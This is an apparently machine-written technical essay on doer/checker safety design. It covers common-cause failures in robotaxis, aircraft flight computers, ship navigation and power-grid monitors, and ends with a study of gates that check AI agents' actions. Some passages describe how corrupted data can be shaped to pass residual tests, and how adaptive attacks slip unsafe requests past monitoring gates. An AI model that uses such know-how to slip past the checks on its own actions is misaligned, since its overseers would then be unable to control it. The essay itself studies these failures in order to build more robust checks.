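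A second possible explanation is the loss of phone service. Axios reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and that outside experts on self-driving cars suspected the cars had lost contact with the remote workers. If they had, the blackout both increased the need for help and cut off the help. Waymo's account does not mention phone networks, so it neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

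The blackout, the stopped cars and the suspension of service are well documented. The evidence for the backlog is Waymo's statement, which is credible because it reflects badly on the company's planning, but it doesn't include waiting times or the number of stranded cars. The lost phone connections are an inference. Both explanations could be true, with some cars waiting in the queue and others unable to join it. Logs of when each car sent its request and when it received an answer would show whether one or both problems occurred.

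Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so one car might have to move before another could. This is hard to coordinate if the remote-assistance system handles each car separately. A safety case based on one stopped car at a time would have left out this problem and the risk that hundreds of stopped cars pose to ambulances and fire engines.

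Philip Koopman, who named the doer/checker pattern, told Axios that the blackout was a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone masts as well as the power supply, and many more people would need an ambulance.

### JetBlue flight 1230

Environmental causes are harder to investigate when nobody can see them. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial website that copies US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

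The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control its pitch and roll. The airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the second ELAC as the cause. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* states that the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened while control was switching between the ELACs. The notice does not explain whether the switch caused the movement or was a response to it.

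On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle can pass through a chip and change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single-event upset. *Removal of ELAC B L104* (Airbus, 2025), an alert to airlines, identified the weakness in ELAC B hardware running software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware were not affected. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to break the aircraft's structure.

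Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, in most cases by restoring the previous software. Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft might need the change.

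#### Doubts about the Sun

The Sun was quiet that day. In *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025), two radiation specialists at the University of Surrey, called the reference to intense solar radiation "somewhat puzzling" because the aircraft would have met only normal levels for its altitude. The newsletter Aviation's Week in Charts (2025) found no burst of solar protons in the satellite data it examined.

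This counts against a solar storm but not against radiation, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system reach the atmosphere all the time and a single particle can flip a bit. *Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's solar research centre, SIDC, calls a cosmic ray the most plausible cause. The article says Airbus tested different explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and ruled out everything except a radiation upset. The strength of that argument depends on how complete the list of explanations was, and a flipped bit leaves no damage for investigators to find.

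On 11 November, a solar storm briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times normal. Airlines had not yet removed L104, and Aviation's Week in Charts reported no known cases of aircraft pitching down. This is only weak evidence against radiation as the cause of the October event, because we should expect such a short storm to pass without an upset either way. Suppose that at normal radiation levels a harmful upset occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and that the affected fleet flies 2,000 hours every hour. In three hours at ten times the normal level, the expected number of upsets is 0.006.

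#### Why new software could matter

Software cannot stop a particle from hitting a chip, but it can control how the system responds. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that aircraft normally rely on redundant channels to outvote one that suffers an upset. Programmers can also store three copies of important data and restore a corrupted copy from the others, as Daniels and his colleagues did for the landing gear of the Airbus A380.

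Daniels suspects, in what he calls a guess, that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its data had too little protection. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, also thought the new version might take some action in a state that a corrupted value can falsely indicate, but he remained puzzled. According to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?*, Airbus developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. If Daniels is right, a change meant to improve a protection created a way to bypass the aircraft's redundancy.

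Official findings are more cautious than the press statement. The NTSB's preliminary text says Airbus identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor", and does not mention radiation. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, issued on 8 July 2026, still calls a malfunction of the affected ELAC only a possible contributing factor. It also lets airlines install newer approved versions of the computer as well as the old one.

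#### Common cause or single upset?

The public evidence points to one faulty computer, whereas a common-cause failure in ISO's sense requires more than one element to fail. The autopilot kept working and corrected the movement. On that evidence, the event was a single failure that the rest of the system did not contain in time.

Radiation is also unlikely to disable both ELACs of one aircraft by chance. Suppose each has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour of an upset that produces a harmful command. The probability that both have one in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁴. A storm that multiplies radiation by ten raises this a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹², as the varying-conditions model predicts. But a single upset that nothing else blocks has a probability of 10⁻⁷ in normal conditions and 10⁻⁶ in the storm, so the software gap would matter far more than the chance of upsets in both ELACs.

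The software was a potential common cause of failure. Every affected aircraft had the same weakness, so an upset that got through on one could get through on any of them. A solar storm would therefore raise the risk for thousands of aircraft at once, even though each would suffer a separate upset. For a fleet operator or regulator this is a shared failure, although the safety case for a single aircraft would count the upsets as independent events. Regulators were right to act without waiting for proof that a particle had struck flight 1230, because the weakness Airbus had found needed fixing either way.

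In a similar, earlier accident in 2008, one of three air-data units on a Qantas A330 sent out false spikes in the angle of attack. According to SIDC, two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart led the flight computers to push the nose down, which injured more than 100 people. Australian investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely and blamed a software limitation combined with the faulty unit. The other two units were still giving correct data, as the third vane did on flight 888T, but in this case bad data from one unit was enough to pitch the aircraft down.

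### Restricting operation to permitted conditions

If bad conditions cause most joint failures, the obvious defence is to avoid operating in them. Developers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, which lists the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car may drive itself. If the delivery car never drove in slush, the joint failure probability in the example would fall from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

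The car has to recognise slush before it can avoid it. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of slushy demands and the car avoids them by staying parked. The remaining 10% contribute 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is still 250 times the dry-road figure. To bring the contribution of slush down to 10⁻⁸, the detector would have to miss no more than one slushy demand in 2,500.

Even this calculation underestimates the risk if the detector misses the worst cases. "Slush" covers a range of conditions, and an average failure rate of 5% may include some in which the doer and the checker each fail 20% of the time. If those conditions make up a tenth of slush and are the ones the detector misses, the joint failure probability is 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than the two-condition model gave for all slush with no detector.

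A detector is likely to miss the worst cases if it uses the same sensors as the doer and the checker. A camera that cannot see the pallet through a thin, even film of dirt may not see the film either. Better evidence of slush would come from an outside thermometer, roadside stations and reports from vehicles that have just braked on the same street. But a thermometer does not measure grip, a roadside station may be several streets away, and reports from other vehicles need a working data link.

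The detector should also require positive evidence that conditions are good. Certified Control, for example, does not treat missing lidar points as empty road. The delivery car could check that its lidar detects buildings at known distances, and treat itself as outside its permitted domain when too many of them disappear. This would work in fog, but would not reveal ice on a road that the lidar can still detect.

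Waymo's response to the blackout is partly a detector of this kind. The company said it was giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which should reduce requests and shorten the backlog. But if the same blackout disables the mobile network, a car may not receive that information. A car that infers a power cut from several dark junctions in a row would not depend on the network. More decisive driving also removes some of the human checking, so Waymo would need evidence that its cars judge dark junctions well without it.

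A restriction based on solar storms would not have protected flight 1230, because radiation levels were normal that day. SIDC recommends both monitoring space weather in real time and making the electronics more robust. Monitoring could help in a severe storm, such as one in 1956 that, according to Ryden and Dyer, was 100 times as intense as the storm of November 2025. But if normal radiation can trigger a dangerous failure, the designers have to remove the weakness that allows it.

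Leaving the permitted domain can be dangerous too. If slush begins to form when the delivery car is halfway through its route, the fallback has to stop the car on the same slippery road that made stopping necessary. One solution is to act early and in stages. If the car assumes the lower friction as soon as the temperature nears freezing, it can slow from 40 to 21 km/h, which keeps its braking distance at about 9 metres. It can then look for a place to park before its sensors get worse.

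A whole fleet also needs somewhere to go. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. If they had all returned at once, they would have added to traffic on streets where the lights were still out.

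## Why a comparison cannot detect an error common to both its inputs

A divergence measurement, such as the delivery car's comparison of commanded and measured deceleration, needs an alarm threshold that allows for ordinary sensor noise. Suppose the car measures its sideways position in the lane in two ways, with independent random errors that each have a standard deviation of 5 cm. The difference between the two readings then has a standard deviation of about 7 cm. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 21 cm gives a false alarm on about 0.3% of comparisons. At ten comparisons a second, that could mean more than one false alarm a minute, so designers may require several large differences in a row before raising an alarm.

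### How a shared error cancels

Let x be the true position, c an error that both readings contain, and e₁ and e₂ their separate errors:

reading 1 = x + c + e₁

reading 2 = x + c + e₂

reading 1 − reading 2 = e₁ − e₂

The shared error c cancels in the subtraction, so the alarm behaves the same way whether c is 6 cm or 6 km. A lower threshold or better sensors will expose smaller separate errors but will not expose c. Averaging the two readings does not remove c either, because the average still contains all of it.

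The shared error can change over time. On flight 888T, the errors in the two frozen angle-of-attack vanes grew equally as the aircraft slowed.

A prediction can contain the same error as the measurement that tests it. Software often predicts a position by adding the commanded movement to the last measured position. Suppose the delivery car is 10 metres along a street, but its position sensor reads 10.6. The software commands a movement of 5 metres and predicts a reading of 15.6. The car moves to 15 metres, the sensor reads 15.6, and the comparison shows no gap. The comparison has checked how far the car moved, but not where it is. It could catch a sudden 0.6-metre jump in the sensor's error, but not an error that grew to 0.6 metres one centimetre at a time.

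### What close agreement is worth

Now let s² be the variance of each reading's total error, and r the correlation between the two total errors. The variance of the difference is:

Var(difference) = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

The standard deviation of the difference between the readings can be small because the readings are accurate (s is small) or because their errors are strongly correlated (r is close to 1). It is 10 cm in every row of the table.

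| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of each reading's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 cm |
| 0.9 | 22 cm |
| 0.99 | 71 cm |
| 0.999 | 2.2 m |

Nobody can tell from the differences alone which row applies. Any of these pairs could also have a fixed offset of any size, because a fixed offset does not change the variance.

Agreement is still good evidence against separate faults. Suppose there is a 98.9% chance that both sensors are right, a 1% chance that one of them has a fault of its own, and a 0.1% chance that a shared fault has shifted both. If the readings agree, and a separate fault would always have made them differ, the chance that something is wrong falls from 1.1% to about 0.1%. All of that remaining risk is the shared fault, which is about as likely as before. If such a fault persists, further agreement will not make it less likely, so a long record of agreement in a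 safety case cannot show that there is no shared fault.

Two readings can agree more closely than they should. If two sensors are each known to have errors of about 5 cm but their readings differ by only about 1 cm, the formula gives a correlation of 0.98 between their errors, and both may be getting their data from one source. A test for differences that are too small could detect this, but it would miss a fixed offset shared by both sensors, because each sensor's separate errors would still vary as usual.

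### When a controller acts on the shared error

A shared error does more damage when a controller uses the reading. Suppose the sensor reads x + c when the car's true position is x, and the controller steers until the reading equals its target, t. The car is then at t − c, but every display shows zero error.

Good control makes the car's error match the sensor's offset, c, more exactly. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a stable control loop can track a constant target exactly if it contains an integrator, a component that adds up the error over time. The integrator keeps adjusting the steering until the measured error is zero, which moves the car away from its target by exactly c. Integral control can correct steering that pulls to the left, because the sensor registers the effect, but it cannot correct an offset in the sensor itself. In *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor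 bias*, Chandrasekar and Bernstein (2007) studied systems with one input and one output and found that putting controllers in both the forward and the return path of the loop does not make it settle on its target when the actuator and the sensor both have offsets.

Maps can introduce such an offset. Self-driving cars often use a point cloud map to work out where they are and a vector map to plan their route, according to *FlexCloud* (2025). Suppose the delivery car's point cloud map is misaligned with its vector map by 0.6 metres, so the car calculates a position 0.6 metres to the right of its true one. The lane is 3 metres wide and the car is 1.8 metres wide, which leaves 0.6 metres on each side when the car is centred.

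| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Target position | Lane centre |
| Position calculated by the doer | Lane centre |
| Position calculated by the checker, with its own lidar but the same maps | Lane centre |
| Difference between the doer and the checker | 0 |
| Difference between the target and the measurement | 0 |
| True position | 0.6 metres left of centre, with the car's side on the lane line |

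In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) calculated that a passenger car on US roads can tolerate a sideways error of up to 0.57 metres on freeways and 0.29 metres on local streets, so an offset of 0.6 metres exceeds both limits. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides the permitted error equally between the map and the car's live positioning, which gives each about 8 cm for lane keeping on local roads. A car that compares positions from the same map cannot measure the map's error, so someone has to check it separately.

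Cancellation can also be useful. In the process *FlexCloud* describes, mapmakers create the vector map from the point cloud map. A shift in the point cloud then moves the lanes by the same amount, so the car still drives in the middle of the real lane. The shift would cause trouble only when the car combined its maps with an outside position, such as one from a satellite receiver.

*Radar-based Pose Optimization for HD Map Generation* (2026) separates a map's overall sideways offset from errors in the spacing of its lines, and gives a wrongly positioned reference map as one cause of the offset. Comparing two separately made maps would reveal the offset but not which map was wrong.

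### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) describes how the autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. As a check, the autopilot also estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning, which uses speed and heading but ignores wind and current. If the two positions had differed by more than 200 metres, a loud alarm would have sounded.

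After the cable to the GPS antenna came apart, the receiver switched to dead reckoning too. It used the same gyrocompass and speed readings as the autopilot, so the two positions were almost identical and the alarm did not sound. Even the lowest limit the crew could have set, 10 metres, would probably not have helped.

The autopilot kept the calculated position on the track while wind and current carried the ship off it. By the end of the 32-hour voyage, the error had grown to more than 17 miles. At that average rate, a comparison with the true position would have shown a difference of more than 200 metres within about a quarter of an hour.

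The ship's Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land, showed the correct position when the officers checked it after the grounding. The autopilot could use either the GPS receiver or the Loran-C receiver, but not both at once. The GPS receiver's warning lasted about a second and sounded in a room behind the bridge console. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) concluded that comparing independent receivers might have prevented the accident. It also blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their poor training and the design of the bridge system.

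The comparison was reasonable when the ship left port. It stopped working when the GPS position changed its provenance, meaning the set of sensors, channels and records on which a piece of evidence depends. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read the mark. The receiver's backup dead-reckoning mode kept positions available, but this disabled the check on them. The receiver that replaced it had no such mode and sent no position when it lost the satellites, which should have triggered the alarm immediately.

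The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* describes a ship that ran aground twice in 11 minutes while its crew concentrated on an electronic chart. Measuring two distances by radar would have shown the crew their true position.

### Errors that fit the model

A system with many different sensors can use a model to check whether their readings fit together. Power-grid control centres do this with state estimation. Software calculates the state of the grid that best fits the meter readings, then works out what each meter should read in that state. The differences between the actual and expected readings are called residuals, and large residuals suggest a bad meter.

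Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed this test for a simplified linear model:

z = Hx + e

The meter readings are modeled as z = Hx + e, where z is the list of readings, x is the state, e is the list of errors, and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. The software computes an estimate x̂ of the state and raises an alarm if the size of the residuals, z − Hx̂, exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues proved that adding an error of the form Hc to the readings shifts the estimated state by c and leaves the residuals unchanged. The altered readings are exactly what the meters would show if the state were x + c, so the new estimate fits them as well as the old estimate fit the original readings.

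Unequal errors can also escape detection. Suppose the delivery car is on a street 6 metres wide, and its centre is 4 metres from the left kerb and 2 metres from the right. If one measured distance is wrong by 0.6 metres, the two no longer add up to 6, and a residual test can detect the error. If the measurements are instead 3.4 and 2.6 metres, the errors are opposite but the total is still 6, as it would be for a car 0.6 metres further left.

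Liu and colleagues studied deliberate errors, but they note that engineers already knew accidental errors could have the same effect. If the control centre has a wrong record of which power lines are connected, the residual test may not detect it. Related errors in several meters can also give a good meter the largest residual, so software that removes the worst-fitting reading may discard a correct one, as the A320's computers did.

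Xiao and Weng (2026) showed in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that the limit also applies to the full alternating-current model of a grid, which is nonlinear. They treat each set of readings that physics allows as a point on a surface. The residual measures how far the actual readings are from this surface, so it cannot reveal an error that moves the readings along the surface. This also limits machine-learning detectors that learn the surface from past data.

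Other checks may still detect an error common to both inputs. Tracking readings over time might reveal a sudden change, and Liu and colleagues point out that experienced operators may recognise an unusual state.

Watching for longer can expose a sensor's constant offset, but not always. Suppose a motor's temperature above its surroundings halves every minute. After ten minutes, almost none of the true excess is left, so any excess the sensor still shows is mostly its offset. A parked car's position does not fade. However long the car stays there, a reading of 10.6 metres could mean that it is at 10.6 metres and the sensor is accurate, or that it is at 10 metres and the sensor reads 0.6 metres too high. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) shows more generally that if some part of a system's state persists unchanged (the matrix describing its motion has an eigenvalue of 1) and every sensor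 may have a constant offset, the readings alone cannot determine both the state and the offsets. Some models of power networks have this property.

### How many wrong channels a checker can tolerate

The theory of doer/checker systems often assumes that the checker has the system's true state as an input. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, define the checking mechanism as a function of that state and the doer's proposed action. A real checker has to estimate the state from measurements.

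Al-Eryani (2026) worked out when such an estimate is good enough if some measurements are false, in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*. His example is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances load between cells. Many of the measurements come from phones, which an attacker might own.

Suppose q measurement channels may be wrong, by any amount, and the monitor does not know which ones. Al-Eryani considers a monitor that hands control to the fallback only when the system has left a defined trigger region. The safety-relevant output is whatever the monitor needs to know to decide whether the system is safe. With no measurement noise and no reaction delay, this monitor keeps the system safe, whatever the doer does, if and only if the safety-relevant output can still be worked out from the remaining channels after any 2q are removed.

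Suppose all the sensors measure the same quantity, such as the distance to the pallet. The condition then requires at least one sensor to remain after 2q are removed, so the system needs at least 2q + 1 sensors.

| Sensors | Wrong readings tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 5 or 6 | 2 |

The number doubles because the checker cannot tell true readings from an equal number of false ones that agree with each other. If four sensors read 30, 30, 12 and 12 metres, and up to two may be wrong, the pallet could be at either distance. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) gives the same limit for recovering a system's full state, which is impossible when half or more of the sensors are corrupted.

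If the sensors measure different things, the checker can tolerate q wrong readings only if every pair of states it has to tell apart produces different readings on more than 2q sensors. A car with ten sensors cannot tolerate even one wrong reading about ice if only two of them respond to ice.

The checker needs to know only part of the state. In Al-Eryani's simulated network of six cells, the monitor tolerated one wrong channel when the safety condition covered every cell separately, two when only one cell mattered, and three when the condition concerned the total load. Similarly, the delivery car's checker can decide whether to brake for the pallet from the car's speed, the road's grip and the distance to the pallet. If it does not use the map to decide whether the pallet is in the car's lane, the 0.6-metre map offset cannot affect the veto.

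When the 2q condition fails, a monitor can still keep the system safe by intervening if any explanation of the readings implies danger. With readings of 30, 30, 12 and 12 metres, it would brake for a pallet at 12 metres. Al-Eryani compared this approach with a monitor that accepted a single explanation chosen by the attacker. That monitor never intervened, and the simulated system reached nearly 53 times its safe limit. The monitor that considered every explanation handed over control at step 13, and the system peaked at 58% of the limit.

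This caution causes unnecessary interventions. Noise makes them more frequent because it widens the range of states that could explain the readings. An attacker may also be able to trigger the fallback at will. The cautious monitor is safe only if no more than q channels are wrong, since otherwise the true state may not be among the states it checks.

### Channels known to be right

The required number of channels doubles because the checker cannot identify the faulty ones. If some channels are known to be right, the condition only has to hold when any of the others are removed. If the trusted channels are enough to determine the safety-relevant output, the checker can still determine it when every other channel is wrong. For example, one trusted distance sensor is enough to establish the pallet's position, even if ten others all indicate the same different position.

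Al-Eryani's network had six channels from phones and a few counters that were calculated inside the base stations, so attackers with phones could not forge them. With two counters, the monitor tolerated one wrong channel. With three, the counters could determine the state by themselves, so the monitor tolerated errors in all six phone channels. Without information about which channels to trust, a monitor would have tolerated only two wrong channels among the same nine.

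A reason to trust a channel has to come from outside the comparison. On the Royal Majesty, agreement between the GPS receiver and the autopilot was no reason to trust either. A good reason to trust the Loran-C receiver over them was that it did not depend on the gyrocompass, the speed readings or the GPS antenna.

Al-Eryani also tested a monitor that gave five software agents trust scores based on how well their reports matched what the others expected. When one agent gave a wrong report, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When all five accurately reported false measurements, no score fell below 0.48, even as the system left its safe region. The monitor could detect an agent that disagreed with the others, but it had no independent source of data for detecting that all five were wrong.

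### From attackers to accidental faults

Part of the theorem applies directly to accidents, because a monitor that is safe against every possible set of false values on q channels is also safe against whatever values a fault produces on them. The theorem's other assumptions must still hold, including a linear model and a working fallback. The theorem also assumes that the set of wrong channels stays the same, so it does not cover a fault that moves between channels, such as an intermittent fault in a connector that several sensors share.

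If the 2q condition fails, the theorem shows only that some combination of errors could defeat the monitor, not that a fault will produce those errors. The doer must also be able to drive the system into the hidden unsafe state, which it could not do in 5 of the 14 configurations Al-Eryani tested.

Independent faults seldom produce matching errors. If two of four distance sensors each get stuck at one of 100 equally likely values, they show the same value only 1% of the time. A shared cause makes a match much more likely, as with the frozen vanes on flight 888T.

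An attacker also needs an accurate model of the system to keep the errors consistent. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model with a 1% error, the false readings became detectable in 92% of trials, compared with 76% for a 0.5% error. A map offset produces consistent errors without a model, because it shifts every position calculated from that map by the same amount.

Engineers can also overestimate how many wrong channels their system tolerates. Al-Eryani fitted a model to simulated measurements, with an error of about 0.14%. An exact mathematical test on the fitted model gave a tolerance of three channels, although the true number was one. The small error made some hidden states look detectable, but only through differences too small to measure in practice. When he required the differences to exceed a minimum size, the test gave the correct tolerance of one channel.

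For accidental faults, q should be the number of channels that one cause can corrupt, not the number of parts that break. Suppose the delivery car has three position channels that all use the same map. One map error makes all three wrong, so q is 3. If the checker does not know which channels to doubt, it needs four more that do not use the map, for seven in total. One channel is enough if engineers can show, without relying on the map, that it is right.

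## Making and testing an independent measurement of divergence

An independent channel protects a system only if the checker uses it well. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, compared several ways of using such a channel on a simulated power grid, where an AI agent was the doer and a "gate" was the checker.

### A gate that shares the agent's evidence

Solar units raise the voltage on the lines they feed, so grid operators sometimes cap their output. In Xia's scenario, the agent requests higher caps for a group of these units. The gate has to check whether this would raise the voltage anywhere on the network more than 5% above nominal.

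An ordinary gate runs the request through a computer model of the network. The model uses records of how the network's parts are connected and an estimate of the present voltages, which software calculates from a few network sensors, load forecasts and telemetry from the solar units. The agent uses the same records and estimate, so an error in either can lead the agent to propose an unsafe increase and the gate to approve it. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure.

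Xia added 26 solar systems to a standard test network with 123 buses (connection points). One simulation held the true state of the grid and a separate model held the operator's view, so Xia could compare every decision with the truth. All 1,654 requests would bring the highest voltage close to the limit. Safe requests would leave it at most 1% below the limit, and unsafe ones would push it up to about 1.5% above.

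Xia then corrupted the solar telemetry in a way designed to pass the usual tests for bad data. The table shows how often each gate approved unsafe requests under this attack and how often it rejected safe requests when the data were accurate.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, corrupted telemetry | Safe requests rejected, accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
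| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary gate that reads the solar telemetry a second time | 94% | 3% |
| Four smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Four smart meters, used to recalculate the highest voltage | 3.2% | 21% |
| Same, followed by a small trial of the action | 3.1% | 22% |

With accurate data, the ordinary gate approved only 3% of unsafe requests, so its logic was sound. Stricter margins blocked more unsafe requests, but they also blocked most of the safe ones. Rereading the telemetry did not help because the second reading came through the same corrupted channel. The smart meters helped because they report through a channel the attacker did not control.

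The independent gate's 22% false-rejection rate comes from a deliberately hard test. With the meters alone, the gate rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, and 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. Xia expects almost no false rejections farther from the limit, so an operator could reserve the extra check for requests near it.

### Test the safety claim directly

The first of Xia's three design rules explains the difference between 58% and 3.2% in the table. Both gates read the same four meters. One asked whether the meters agreed with the estimate, and the other used the meter readings to work out whether the action was safe:

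measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit

Suppose a meter reads 104.2% of nominal voltage, the corrupted estimate is 103.7%, and the model predicts a rise of 1.2 percentage points. The meter reading and the estimate differ by only 0.5 points, and since the meters have a typical error of about 0.3 points, a comparison would probably treat the difference as noise. But adding the predicted rise to the estimate gives 104.9%, which is allowed, while adding it to the meter reading gives 105.4%, which is not.

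The delivery car can apply the same rule. Suppose it needs 9 metres to stop, the doer calculates that the pallet is 11 metres away, and the checker's own radar measures 8.5 metres. If the disagreement alarm sounds only when the two distances differ by at least 3 metres, the 2.5-metre gap will not trigger it. A checker that compares the radar distance with the stopping distance will veto the action, because 8.5 metres is less than the 9 metres the car needs.

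Keeping the independent reading separate also matters. Xia fed the same four meter readings into the software that estimates the voltages, then compared a gate using that estimate with the one that recalculated the claim directly. To make the comparison fair, Xia tuned both gates to reject 10% of safe requests on half of the cases and tested them on the other half. The gate using the improved estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, and the direct check approved 8%. Both gates rejected 15% to 18% of safe requests in the test half, above the 10% target, but the difference between them was not significant.

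The estimator performed badly because it combined four correct readings with a lot of corrupted telemetry and assigned both about the same accuracy. At the metered points, the readings typically removed only 16% of the error. A car that combines all its sensor readings into one estimate can dilute a good reading in the same way. If four readings that share an error put the pallet at 11 metres and the radar puts it at 8.5, the average is 10.5 metres, and the car appears to have room to stop.

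Giving the solar telemetry much less weight brought the estimator's figure down to about 10%, close to the direct check, but designers must know in advance which channel to distrust. Estimation also helps when only a few readings are wrong. When the attacker controlled the telemetry of one group of solar units, the reweighted estimator approved 8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the direct check.

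### Choose checkpoints that bad data cannot steer

Xia's gate took its four meter readings where the model predicted the largest voltage rise from the requested action. When it instead took them where the model predicted the highest voltage, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%. The predicted voltage depends on the corrupted estimate, so false data could direct the readings away from the places in danger.

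The delivery car's checker should therefore aim its radar along the path that the steering command will produce. If it only measures the distance to objects on the doer's list, it will never check for a pallet that the list omits. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the doer could give a Certified Control checker coordinates to measure. For the same reason, the checker would need to check that those coordinates covered the whole path.

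The prediction needs the same protection, as Xia found by letting the attacker adapt to each gate. The network model calculated the voltage rise from each solar unit's reported output, so false reports could make the predicted rise too small. Attacks that exploited this weakness got 87% of unsafe requests past the independent gate. Xia fixed it by calculating the rise from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker could not change.

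Xia then repeated the test with attacks adapted to the corrected gates. The independent gate approved 20% of unsafe requests, compared with 78% for the estimator that included the meters and 36% for the reweighted version. Most of the unsafe requests that the independent gate approved would exceed the limit only slightly. Of the requests that would exceed it by more than 0.5%, the independent gate approved 1.7%, while the estimator with the meters approved 43%. The attacker chose from a limited set of strategies, so a more capable attacker might do better. The 20% figure is a fairer guide to performance against an informed attacker than the 3.1% figure.

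Ordinary faults can distort a prediction too. Suppose a warehouse robot has a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second and requests an increase to 2. If a faulty wheel sensor reports that the robot is already moving at 1.9, a checker that starts from the reported speed will predict almost no increase in stopping distance. The checker can avoid this error by starting from the current limit, which lets it predict the full increase.

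### Try a small action first

Smart meters cannot correct a mistake in the model's predicted rise. In one of Xia's tests, the records listed a solar unit on the wrong phase of the three-phase network, so the model predicted the rise in the wrong place. The meters' phase labels came from the same records. The ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests in these cases, and recalculating the claim from the meters reduced this only to 28%.

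Xia's remedy was to carry out a quarter or half of the requested change, measure how the voltages responded and compare the response with the prediction. The gate subtracts the reading before the trial from the reading after it, so any constant error in a meter cancels. The cancellation is useful here because the gate only needs the change in voltage. Together, the direct check and the trial reduced unsafe approvals to 12% when phase labels were wrong, and from 24% to 10% when the records understated a line's electrical impedance.

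A car can test the road's grip by braking gently before it needs to brake hard. If the car slows at *a* metres per second squared on a level road, the friction coefficient is at least *a* divided by 9.8. Gentler braking establishes a lower minimum, so it provides weaker evidence of grip.

| Deceleration achieved in the test | Minimum friction coefficient shown | Braking distance from 40 km/h if the car relies on no more grip than this |
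|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.10 | 62 metres |
| 2 m/s² | 0.20 | 31 metres |
| 4 m/s² | 0.41 | 15 metres |
| 7 m/s² | 0.71 | 9 metres |

The car should measure its deceleration with an accelerometer rather than its wheel-speed sensors, which are unreliable when the wheels slip. As with the smart meters, subtracting a reading taken just before the test removes any constant offset in the accelerometer.

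The trial is itself risky, because even light braking on ice can make a car slide, especially in a bend. Another car may also be close behind. If the test car brakes at 4 m/s² for half a second, it loses about 7 km/h, and a following driver who takes a second to react will be 1.5 metres closer by then. The car should therefore test on a straight stretch, after a working sensor has confirmed that the space around it is clear. It should start with very light braking and brake harder only if the response is normal.

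Xia's gate limited the risk by allowing for a real response 1.5 times the predicted one. Each trial applied half of the change if that would still be safe at the larger response, and a quarter otherwise. Still, with wrong phase labels, 0.1% of the simulated trials pushed the voltage over the limit.

A small trial can also miss the problem. In a later experiment with AI agents, 44 of the 135 settings that the gate approved after a quarter-size trial were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size trial. This may be partly because the gate used the smaller trial when there was less room for error. But the smaller trial also produced a weaker signal, often less than twice the measurement noise.

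Engineers learn little from a trial about conditions it does not reach. Brakes that work at low pressure may fail at high pressure, and a dry patch of road is no evidence about the ice beyond it. A robot arm can lift a box one centimetre and compare the measured weight with the expected one before swinging it across a room. This limits the damage if the grip fails at once, but the box may still slip when the arm accelerates.

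### AI agents with an optional check

Xia also tested whether AI agents would look for independent evidence without a gate. The agents ran on three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They could run the estimator and the network model, read smart meters and try part of an action before approving, reducing, rejecting or escalating a request. Xia ran 1,500 episodes based on 150 grid situations.

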